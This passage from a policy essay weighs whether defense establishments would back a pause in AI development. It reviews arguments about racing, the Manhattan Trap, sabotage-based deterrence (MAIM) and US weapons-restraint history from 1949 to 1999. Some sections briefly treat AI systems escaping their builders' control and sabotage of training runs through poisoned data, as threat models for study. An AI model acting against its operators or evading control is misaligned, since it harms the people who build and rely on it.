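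A lead can also matter without being decisive. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize or defend territory, such as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan that began by disabling nearby American forces. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear war wins. A better army helps less in such a crisis than in an ordinary war. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, but the United States still can't make it give up its nuclear weapons.

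Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. He thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. A defense establishment that agreed with him would have less reason to fear a rival that cheated on a pause, and less military reason to continue developing AI. But it would also have less reason to want a pause as a way to hold back the rival.

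### The case for staying ahead

The first argument for staying ahead is that someone will gain the advantage, and it should not be an authoritarian government. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes two people who have made this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

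The second argument is that a lead gives a country time to be careful. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and stay ahead, but a country level with its rival would fall behind if it did the same. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, because in it the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. By this argument, a country should widen its lead now so that it has time to slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

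A late pause is difficult because the leader has to know how large its lead is and be willing to use it up. A defense ministry that has spent years trying to get ahead may not recognize when to slow down. The lead may also be smaller than it looks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived.

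Rendall and colleagues also judge that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests China might prefer to let the Americans build it first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use. If so, the United States could slow down with less fear that China would get there first, but it would have to protect its research much better than in a straightforward race.

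### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is self-defeating on its advocates' own assumptions. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are reasonably rational and know this.

One danger is that an American project provokes a war with China. If China believes the project will soon cancel its nuclear deterrent, it has a strong reason to attack the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. According to Katzke and Futerman, China would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race itself. The first condition contradicts their assumption that states are well informed, the second is unlikely because the project would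 need huge data centers, and the third means that the race is close and the United States might lose.

Another danger is losing control of the system. Rivals could match an AI that improved gradually, so only an extremely rapid leap would produce a decisive advantage. Such a leap would leave the least time to make the system safe. A system powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it.

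Even an AI system that stays under human control could harm the country that builds it. A small group with the means to defeat every foreign army would have little to fear from its own courts or legislature. A program meant to protect liberal democracy could therefore end it, especially if officials ran the program quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, much like the situation Roussel and colleagues call Trust. This conclusion is the most doubtful step in their argument, because a state that expects to win may prefer to race rather than accept a draw, as the leader did in the previous section's worked example. Their argument is most persuasive for governments that already think war or disaster fairly likely.

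They are also more optimistic about inspection than some other researchers, and expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, think military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, and propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the difference visible, for example by using separate hardware for military systems.

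The argument about war may appeal to defense officials more than the arguments about concentrated power and loss of control. Concentrated power is mostly a concern for civilians, and officials can tell themselves that their own engineers will keep control of the AI. But planning for a rival's first strike is part of their job, so if an AI program makes one more likely, they have a military reason to consider stopping it.

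### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a race for dominance is dangerous, but they don't expect a voluntary halt to work. They think armed forces want exactly the capabilities that a halt would forbid, and that states will break a treaty without verification or a threat of force behind it. Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

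The reasoning is that a state trying to build superintelligence first endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control. If it succeeds, it could dominate them, and if it loses control, the system could threaten everybody. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

Rival states would start with espionage. If that revealed a serious threat, they could turn to covert sabotage, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee to corrupt the training data, or hacking the training process so that the finished model performs badly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

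A state seeking a decisive military advantage through AI can't easily protect its project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no current defense can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting an above-ground data center. Building underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. A government that understands this should expect to lose its investment, so it either doesn't start the project or lets rivals inspect it. Ordinary commercial AI services are supposed to continue undisturbed.

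A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is useful only if it comes before the project succeeds, and detecting the project in time may be difficult. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble monitoring progress toward artificial general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging service Slack. They also expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying. The point about spying is convincing for today's companies, but less so for a late stage at which governments guard these projects as closely as nuclear weapons.

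Attribution is also a problem. Mueller points out that a victim that can't tell who carried out a cyberattack can't credibly threaten to punish anyone for the next one. Hendrycks and colleagues see some advantage in this. Training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure and cause little diplomatic trouble. But a state that mistakes sabotage for an ordinary failure will just try again. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also say that every side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, which means publicizing the general threat while hiding the individual acts. A government that had heard the threat might then blame a rival for an ordinary software fault.

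The most serious objection concerns escalation. The United States will want to deter attacks on its AI companies, and Mueller thinks this would probably require threatening more harm than the attack caused. Limited sabotage could therefore lead to a much larger conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states spell out in advance the steps from espionage to missile strikes, improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and build data centers far from cities. The last two would reduce the number of people killed, but the first requires cooperation between governments that MAIM assumes won't agree to a halt.

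Under MAIM, states would also leave their largest AI projects vulnerable, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against nuclear missiles. But Mueller lists hardening, concealing and duplicating AI facilities among the ways to discourage an attack, and in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. If the Pentagon followed this advice, it would gradually remove the vulnerability on which MAIM depends.

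Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests combining threats with an agreement in which states first define safety and security standards and the penalties for breaking them, with force as a last resort. He says this differs from a preemptive strike because the threatened state would know which rule it had broken and how to comply. Sabotage would then be a way to enforce a pause, which a defense establishment that doubted its rival's promises might find easier to accept.

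### When the fear is mistaken

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist expects AI to make deception more effective, which would make weapons harder to find. He calls this a "fog of war machine". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but for something that might undermine deterrence, because a state that can't see clearly may misjudge its rival. Both could be right, since AI could make a disarming strike impossible and still leave each side unsure whether the other had found a way to carry one out.

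A RAND report quoted by Government Executive (2018) warned that even a modest gain in AI's ability to track missiles "might substantially undermine a state's sense of security". A worried state might disperse its launchers, build more warheads, or let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. These steps make its deterrent harder to destroy, but also make an accident more likely and may look to its rival like preparations for war. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to integrate AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed.

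Defense planners also have an incentive to believe the worst. If they dismiss a rival's real breakthrough, their country may have no chance to recover, whereas exaggerating one mostly wastes money in the short term. Exaggeration also raises the risk of war, but that risk is harder to see and easier to blame on the other side. Fearon's arguments could therefore be correct and still have little effect on what a defense ministry recommends.

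A ministry's fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage from AI can lead it to support a late pause, because it wants the rival's program frozen. The same fear can also lead it to oppose a pause, because a single doubtful intelligence report could persuade it that the rival was continuing in secret.

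## Weapons restraints that armed forces resisted, 1949–1974

American leaders have had to decide before whether to forgo a weapon that a rival might be building in secret. Between 1949 and 1974 they considered giving up the hydrogen bomb, nuclear tests, and missiles that carry several warheads. The armed forces opposed restraint each time, and the weapons or the tests eventually went ahead. Historians study these cases because restraint failed, and all three come from one country, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. They are useful because officials wrote down their reasons, and the files show how military advice reached the president.

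### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and some scientists and officials wanted to respond by building a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses an atomic bomb to ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nobody at the time knew how to make one work.

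Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear program. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he wrote that he believed a memorandum of his had started the debate. The commission referred his proposal for an intensive effort to its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war.

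The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Deuterium was cheap, so the only limit on the explosion was the size of bomb that an aircraft or ship could deliver. Only a full test could establish whether a design worked. All eight members present hoped to avoid developing the weapon. Six wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally, while the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test from a distance. They also thought American atomic bombs were enough to retaliate against a country that broke the pledge.

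The committee also offered the armed forces something in return by recommending studies of how to produce more bomb material, faster work on battlefield atomic weapons, and support for "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to increase their power. These measures resemble what officials later called military safeguards.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) objected in a November memorandum to Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. They wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint wouldn't stop anyone else from building it. The scientists on the committee were unsure whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs, but the Chiefs expected a few hydrogen bombs to replace a larger number of atomic ones and to make better use of scarce ore. The Chiefs judged that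 these considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections.

This was a good answer to the six scientists who wanted a unilateral promise, but it did not address Fermi and Rabi's proposal, which depended on what the Soviet Union agreed to do. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in the New York Review of Books that he had found no record of anyone asking Fermi or Rabi to explain their idea further, and no staff study of it. Oppenheimer had warned a colleague that any plan less binding than the existing American proposal for international control would cause too much dissent to win approval in time.

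Secrecy narrowed the debate further. George Kennan, who led policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. The scientists wanted to declassify enough for a public statement about the hydrogen bomb, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep even its feasibility secret.

Truman asked three people to advise him: Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who opposed the weapon. According to Bundy, the Pentagon's staff revealed little until their superiors had settled on a position, and they were slow to tell the commission's staff what military use the bomb would have. Johnson sent a paper from the Chiefs directly to Truman, in which the Chiefs called for a determined effort but not a crash program. By January 19, 1950, Truman had concluded that the paper "made good sense". On January 31, in a seven-minute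 meeting, he approved the three advisers' recommendation to go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when everyone nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said only that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort. According to a later Defense Department memorandum, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, his January letter to Lilienthal let the Defense Department decide the program's scale and speed jointly with the Atomic Energy Commission.

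The Chiefs' paper clearly influenced Truman, but he might have made the same decision without it. Strauss and the influential senator Brien McMahon were pressing for the bomb, and Acheson had separately concluded that the United States had to find out whether it could be built.

The danger of waiting was probably smaller than the Chiefs believed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered a pessimistic case in which the United States did nothing until the Soviet Union's first, partly thermonuclear test in August 1953, then repeated its actual program at the same speed. It would have tested a full hydrogen bomb in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet Union, and would have had far more atomic bombs throughout. Bundy finds this convincing on technical grounds but thinks no president could have avoided severe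 political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to break through first.

### The proposal to postpone the first test, 1952

The closest historical match to a late pause came two years later, when the weapon was no longer speculative. In March 1951 scientists found a design that seemed likely to work, and the first full test, called Mike, was due on November 1, 1952, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament under Oppenheimer. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was its secretary.

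In May the panel agreed to propose postponing the test. Bush took the idea to Acheson and argued that the government should not set off such a weapon just before an election and leave the next president to deal with the consequences. He also wanted the United States to seek a mutual ban on thermonuclear tests, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

The panel argued that the United States had more to lose militarily if both sides had hydrogen bombs. The United States and its allies had more targets suited to such a weapon, and the Soviet Union, which had less bomb material, would gain more from using it efficiently. An American test would also prove that the weapon was possible and encourage Soviet scientists to hurry. The United States could safely wait because it had a large lead in atomic bombs.

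The panel also warned that fallout from the test would contain clues to the design. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that the Soviet Union may well have learned the essential secret this way, as British scientists did from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. Other scholars doubt that Soviet equipment in 1952 was good enough.

Postponing the 1952 hydrogen bomb test would have set the armed forces back less than it might appear. The device weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected weapons to enter the stockpile only about 18 months after a successful test. The United States was nearly ready to test, so if the Soviet Union had broken a ban, the Americans could have detected the explosion and followed with their own much sooner than if they had stopped work in 1949. A late pause can therefore leave the leader better able to respond to a violation than an early one would.

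Paul Nitze, who had replaced Kennan at the State Department, opposed the plan, arguing that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then test anyway. This is the problem in Gan's model, where a leader's margin of safety shrinks during a pause even if both sides comply. Nitze also doubted that remote monitoring would always be good enough, and expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspections. These objections were serious, but events did not support his remaining argument that getting the hydrogen bomb first might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, with no such agreement in place.

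The proposal had no military sponsor. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Nitze and other diplomats, but no serving officers, among those who met the panel on May 6. In October, Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett quickly dismissed the idea at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal, though he would probably have rejected it. He let officials know that he wouldn't mind a short delay, until after the election, if they found a technical reason for one. They found none, and the test went ahead on schedule.

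According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Oppenheimer's accusers at his security hearings cited the fact that he and Bush had urged Acheson to delay the test. He lost his security clearance in 1954. Other scientists who advised the government could see that they might lose access to a weapon's secrets if they proposed restraint on it.

Barton Bernstein reconstructed the episode in a 1989 article in *International Security*, and in its subtitle he asked whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. Bundy thinks the two governments may have missed a great opportunity, though he was the panel's secretary and not a neutral judge. Soviet accounts are discouraging because they contain no sign that Stalin's government hesitated, but nobody proposed a ban to it. The United States could have proposed a test ban in the summer of 1952 and, if refused, tested a few months later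 than planned.

### The uninspected test moratorium, 1958–1961

President Eisenhower heard proposals to limit testing soon after he replaced Truman. The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956) records that in 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested exploring an end to hydrogen bomb tests. Eisenhower asked for a study from Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Admiral Strauss, who had campaigned for the bomb in 1949 and now led the Atomic Energy Commission. Nothing came of the idea, and in February 1955 Eisenhower told reporters that he saw nothing to gain from a separate test ban.

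Radioactive fallout then made testing unpopular around the world. The National Security Archive describes Eisenhower as personally interested in stopping the tests and his administration as divided. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower brought a group of scientific advisers into the White House, which gave him a source of technical advice outside the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories.

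In January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study of what the United States would lose by halting nuclear tests. The Department of Defense gave its view in March in *The Effects of a Total Suspension or Cessation of Nuclear Testing* (1958). It called it "untenable" to assume that the Soviet Union needed further tests more than the United States did, arguing that the state of each side's warhead technology was a poor measure of its military strength. It also admitted that it hadn't had time to prepare the weapon-by-weapon comparison the study panel wanted.

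Another official assessment, also published by the Office of the Historian, described the losses in more detail. American designers had nearly reached the best possible performance in heavy warheads, but they might need further tests to make light ones for Polaris submarine missiles and missile defenses. They also knew little about explosions at great heights or deep underground. The weapons laboratories would decline, at a rate that would depend partly on how long the halt lasted and whether their staff thought it was permanent.

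This last problem would also affect a pause in AI training. If researchers expect the pause to end soon, they have a reason to stay, and their government can resume quickly. If they expect it to last, many will find other work, which makes the pause harder to reverse but also gives the armed forces a stronger reason to oppose it.

Eisenhower stopped American nuclear testing despite military opposition on October 31, 1958, when negotiations on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November and then stopped as well. There was no treaty or inspection. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first, which weakened even the informal commitment. Neither side resumed for another 20 months.

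During the moratorium, American officials couldn't be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. Underground tests were the hardest to detect, because small ones could look like earthquakes, but other tests could also be missed. *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 2*, written to Kennedy's disarmament adviser in 1961, put the chance of detecting a very small underwater explosion near the Soviet Union or China at 60 to 90 percent. Its estimate for high-altitude explosions assumed that research over the next three years would succeed. That year Kennedy also had the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing assess how well the United States could detect Soviet tests, with a separate supplement on what intelligence agencies knew about Soviet testing during the moratorium.

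On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and set off the first explosion two days later. The series included the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. Soviet engineers must have been preparing for the tests while diplomats were still talking in Geneva.

The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September, but the Joint Chiefs wanted to test in the atmosphere too. In *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*, Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that the Soviet Union would finish its series and then offer another moratorium. He told McNamara, the defense secretary, that atmospheric testing was vital whatever the Soviet Union proposed. He also asked officials not to speak publicly about the alleged harm from Soviet fallout, presumably because American tests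 would soon produce fallout too. Kennedy waited until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests.

In March 1962 Kennedy told the public that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. That lesson is understandable but doesn't quite fit what happened, since inspectors might have noticed the Soviet Union's preparations but couldn't have stopped it from leaving the moratorium openly. The United States suffered mainly because, unlike the Soviet Union, it was not ready to test on a large scale. The halt lasted 34 months without inspection, and a better lesson from its collapse might have been to stay equally ready to resume testing. The armed forces could use either lesson to justify asking for more at the next negotiation, which led to the 1963 test ban.

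### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1974

By the late 1960s American engineers had learned to build multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The armed forces wanted MIRVs because each missile could cover more targets, and a few missiles could overwhelm the defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow.

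The first American flight tests were in August 1968. A ban on such tests would have been fairly easy to monitor, because each side's radars could follow the other's test flights. Monitoring became much harder after deployment, because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. The best opportunity for a ban was therefore before the tests finished.

Political events took up much of that time. The two governments were about to announce arms talks in August 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began only in November 1969. American tests continued in the meantime. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also pointed to Soviet tests of a missile with three warheads, although intelligence analysts disagreed about whether those warheads could hit separate targets.

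In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a nonbinding resolution, introduced by Senator Edward Brooke, that urged President Nixon to propose an immediate mutual freeze on deploying strategic weapons. At the talks in Vienna that month, the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but only with inspectors on the ground, which the Soviet Union had long refused. Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still allow tests.

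Each proposal suited the country that made it. The American one would have stopped Soviet engineers before they had tested a MIRV, while American engineers kept what they had learned from nearly two years of flight tests. The Soviet one would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The American demand for inspection may have been sincere, since defense officials argued that nobody could verify a ban without it. But it also protected a program the Chiefs didn't want to lose, and outsiders can't easily tell a sincere condition from one chosen because the other side will reject it. Arguments over verifying an AI pause are likely to raise the same suspicion.

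The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970. The 1972 SALT agreements froze the number of missile launchers but did not restrict MIRVs. They also strictly limited missile defenses, which removed one of the main reasons for building MIRVs, yet the American program continued. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in the mid-1970s, about five years after the United States. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, so American planners began to worry that a Soviet first strike could destroy American missiles in their silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of a world with MIRVs.

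### How the advice worked

The Chiefs' most effective argument was that the other side would build the weapon anyway. That was an argument against stopping alone, and it was much weaker against a mutual halt that each side could check. Truman heard no serious case for a mutual halt in 1949 or 1952. Stanley's September 2026 warning about "unilateral disarmament" is likewise much weaker against a mutual halt. Whether a president hears the case for a mutual AI pause may depend on whether someone outside the armed forces has the job of making it. Eisenhower had such advisers in 1958, and his was the only one of the three restraints that took effect.

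The armed forces also judged restraint by what they would lose if the other side cheated, and paid less attention to how long their own advantage would last. This made it easy to underestimate a rival's ability to catch up, as Nixon's officials did with MIRVs. A defense ministry leading in AI could make the same mistake, especially if it believed its lead would soon become decisive.

One argument for an AI pause, that the system might not obey its own operators, had no real equivalent in these debates. A hydrogen bomb might poison the atmosphere or provoke a war, but nobody expected it to act against its builders. The scientists who opposed the bomb in 1949 had to rely largely on the harm it would do to foreign civilians, and the Joint Chiefs judged that military needs outweighed this moral objection.

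## Weapons restraints that armed forces accepted, and their conditions

In September 1961 Lemnitzer told McNamara that the United States had to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere whatever the Soviet Union proposed. Less than two years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported a treaty that banned such tests. In 1969 the defense secretary backed giving up biological weapons, and in the 1990s the Joint Chiefs supported a ban on all nuclear tests.

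### The Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 to discuss a ban on all nuclear tests. The talks stalled, as earlier ones had, over how to monitor underground explosions. They settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations much more reliably from a distance.

The narrower ban suited the Joint Chiefs of Staff because it allowed underground testing and so needed no inspectors. According to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963), they had concluded in June that a comprehensive ban without adequate on-site inspection would be incompatible with national security.

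The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the finished treaty by four criteria in a secret paper, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated August 12, a week after the three governments signed. The treaty should not lock in an important Soviet advantage, successful Soviet cheating should not seriously affect the military balance, and the United States should be able to withdraw easily. Under the fourth criterion, if the treaty fell short on either of the first two, it had to bring compensating gains elsewhere.

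On a strict reading, it did fall short. The Soviet Union was ahead in the largest warheads, and the treaty would stop the United States from catching up. Soviet engineers, meanwhile, could use underground tests to erase any American lead in small battlefield weapons. The Chiefs accepted this partly because they had never thought the largest warheads important. They also expected political gains, because the treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

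They were not very worried about secret Soviet tests and called the likely progress from them "a relatively minor factor". They worried more that the Soviet Union would suddenly leave the treaty and begin a long series of tests, much as it had ended the moratorium in 1961. Their most serious reservation was that "euphoria" would make the West less willing to pay for its defense.

Their support therefore depended on four safeguards:

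- The United States would conduct a comprehensive, aggressive and continuing program of underground tests, to add to its knowledge and improve its weapons in every area of military significance.
- It would maintain modern nuclear laboratories and research programs that could attract and keep the scientists on whom progress depended.
- It would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly, if national security required them or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
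- It would improve, within feasible and practical limits, its ability to monitor the treaty, detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity.

The second and third safeguards dealt with problems from the moratorium, when officials feared that the laboratories would decline and when the Soviet Union caught the United States unready to test on a large scale.

The safeguards then became part of the bargaining in the Senate. Majority Leader Mike Mansfield and Minority Leader Everett Dirksen asked the president for a public statement to calm their colleagues. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" covering all four safeguards in slightly different words. He also made promises about other concerns, such as Soviet troops in Cuba and his authority to use nuclear weapons. The Press (1963),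 a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Dirksen would vote for the treaty and expected the letter to help with senators who feared that the ban favored the Soviet Union. Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, remained opposed.

On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 history of the safeguards, credits the assurances with winning over Dirksen and, through him, the Senate. The treaty had 14 votes to spare and might have passed with weaker assurances, but Russell's case against it would have been much stronger if the Chiefs had supported him.

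The government kept its promise to test underground. Underground testing increased after 1963, according to Gerber (2023) in *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In October of that year the Atomic Energy Commission was already changing its budget to give the weapons program more money, according to correspondence in a U.S. Congress hearing on the safeguards. Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, said in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the Poseidon and Minuteman III, the first American missiles to carry MIRVs, would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, partly because the Chiefs had required a promise to continue testing underground.

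The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests did not last as well. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department ran a joint readiness program that planned for a possible return to full-scale tests in the Pacific, and the Joint Chiefs regularly reported on whether the government was honoring the safeguards. Their fifteenth report, listed in a Department of Defense chronology, covered the period to September 1976. In it they rated readiness to test as adequate, but support for underground testing and the laboratories as only marginally adequate. By then President Ford had reduced the commitment from prompt resumption to a "basic capability", because readiness was expensive and underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important. In 1993 Congress banned spending on readiness for atmospheric tests. The United States never resumed them, but the promise had made the treaty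 easier to accept.

### A ban on all tests, 1995–1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Clinton decided in August 1995 to seek a ban on tests of any yield. The United States had last tested in September 1992, just before a congressional moratorium took effect, so he was asking the armed forces to give up the right to resume testing, which is easier than ending an active program.

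A total ban would end the underground tests that had made the 1963 treaty acceptable, so the government relied instead on the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which Congress had established in 1993 to keep existing warheads safe and reliable. Its scientists look for faults in aging warheads using data from about 1,000 past tests, supercomputer simulations, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

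The Pentagon worried about the decade or so before the program's main facilities would be ready. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995), Robert Bell explained that engineers might find a fault so serious in an indispensable type of warhead that they would have to completely redesign it. To trust the new version, they would have to test it at least to the stage where fusion boosts the atomic explosion, which meant a yield of up to 500 tons of TNT. The Pentagon wanted the treaty to allow such tests. The White House thought other countries were very unlikely to agree, so Clinton instead promised that he would be prepared to leave the treaty if his secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a critical weapon.

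The Independent reported that Clinton had overruled his Pentagon advisers. Bell denied that anyone had been overruled and said the relevant agencies' recommendation had been unanimous. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Pentagon lost the clause it had asked for but gained a way to deal with the fault it feared.

The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* lists the six conditions that resulted, most of which adapt the Chiefs' 1963 list. Stockpile Stewardship replaced underground testing. The promises to maintain the laboratories and a basic ability to resume tests remained, while the promise on monitoring became separate commitments to improve test detection and intelligence on foreign nuclear programs. Safeguard F, the promise on withdrawal, was new.

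In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) admitted that American monitors would not detect very small tests with high confidence, and promised research to improve them.

*Statement by the Former Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Shalikashvili, Powell and colleagues, 1998) endorsed ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) "With these Safeguards". Its four signatories had served as chairmen under Presidents Carter, Reagan, Bush and Clinton, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for prompt CTBT ratification*. Henry Shelton, the chairman when the Senate voted in 1999, also testified that the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards.

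The directors of the three weapons laboratories were more cautious. Senator Carl Levin asked whether they would rely on Stockpile Stewardship as a substitute for testing, and their answers appear in the Congressional Record (1999) for October 8. Bruce Tarter of Livermore said yes, provided that Safeguard F was in place. John Browne of Los Alamos wanted both Safeguard F and sustained funding. Paul Robinson of Sandia also accepted the program as a substitute, but another senator noted that Robinson thought it could take as long as 20 years to complete.

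Supporters could cite Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. He had written in 1997 that his scientists had found several problems since 1992 for which they would once have wanted a nuclear test, and had solved them with calculations, laboratory experiments and old test data. Opponents replied that only nuclear explosions could prove the new methods worked. Senator Jeff Sessions also called the treaty "a form of unilateral disarmament", although it was meant to bind every nuclear power. He expected many countries not to comply. Stanley's phrase from September 2026 may therefore be harder to answer than it looks, since a skeptic who expects cheating can also apply it to a mutual agreement.

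In October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, with 48 senators for, 51 against and one voting present, far short of the two-thirds needed. The safeguards were hardly controversial. Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, did not object to them, and the Senate added them to the resolution by unanimous consent before voting it down. Verification was a larger obstacle, and one senator listed it first among his concerns after the Armed Services Committee's hearing, according to the Congressional Record.

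Military support was not enough to get the treaty through the Senate in 1999, when senior figures in the majority party worked against the president, whereas in 1963 the leader of the opposing party had helped the president. The retired general John Shalikashvili later studied the Senate's objections and again found that the treaty's advantages outweighed its disadvantages (Bleek, 2001, *Shalikashvili Issues Report Supporting Test Ban Treaty*), but the Senate still did not approve it.

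The substitute for testing did better than its critics feared, at least in its first decade. By 2009 the secretaries of defense and energy had sent the president 13 annual assessments that the weapons were safe and reliable without testing. Congress spent $68.9 billion on the program from 1996 to 2008, a fair indication of what the armed forces' conditions can cost. The treaty's opponents still complained of old factories and lost expertise.

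### Biological weapons, 1969–1972

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969 without a treaty, inspections or a Soviet promise to do the same. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified documents. Laird, the defense secretary, had asked for a review that April because he expected growing criticism of the weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave Kissinger, his former Harvard colleague, studies showing that the weapons carried high risks and had limited military use. The president's science advisers recommended destroying the stocks.

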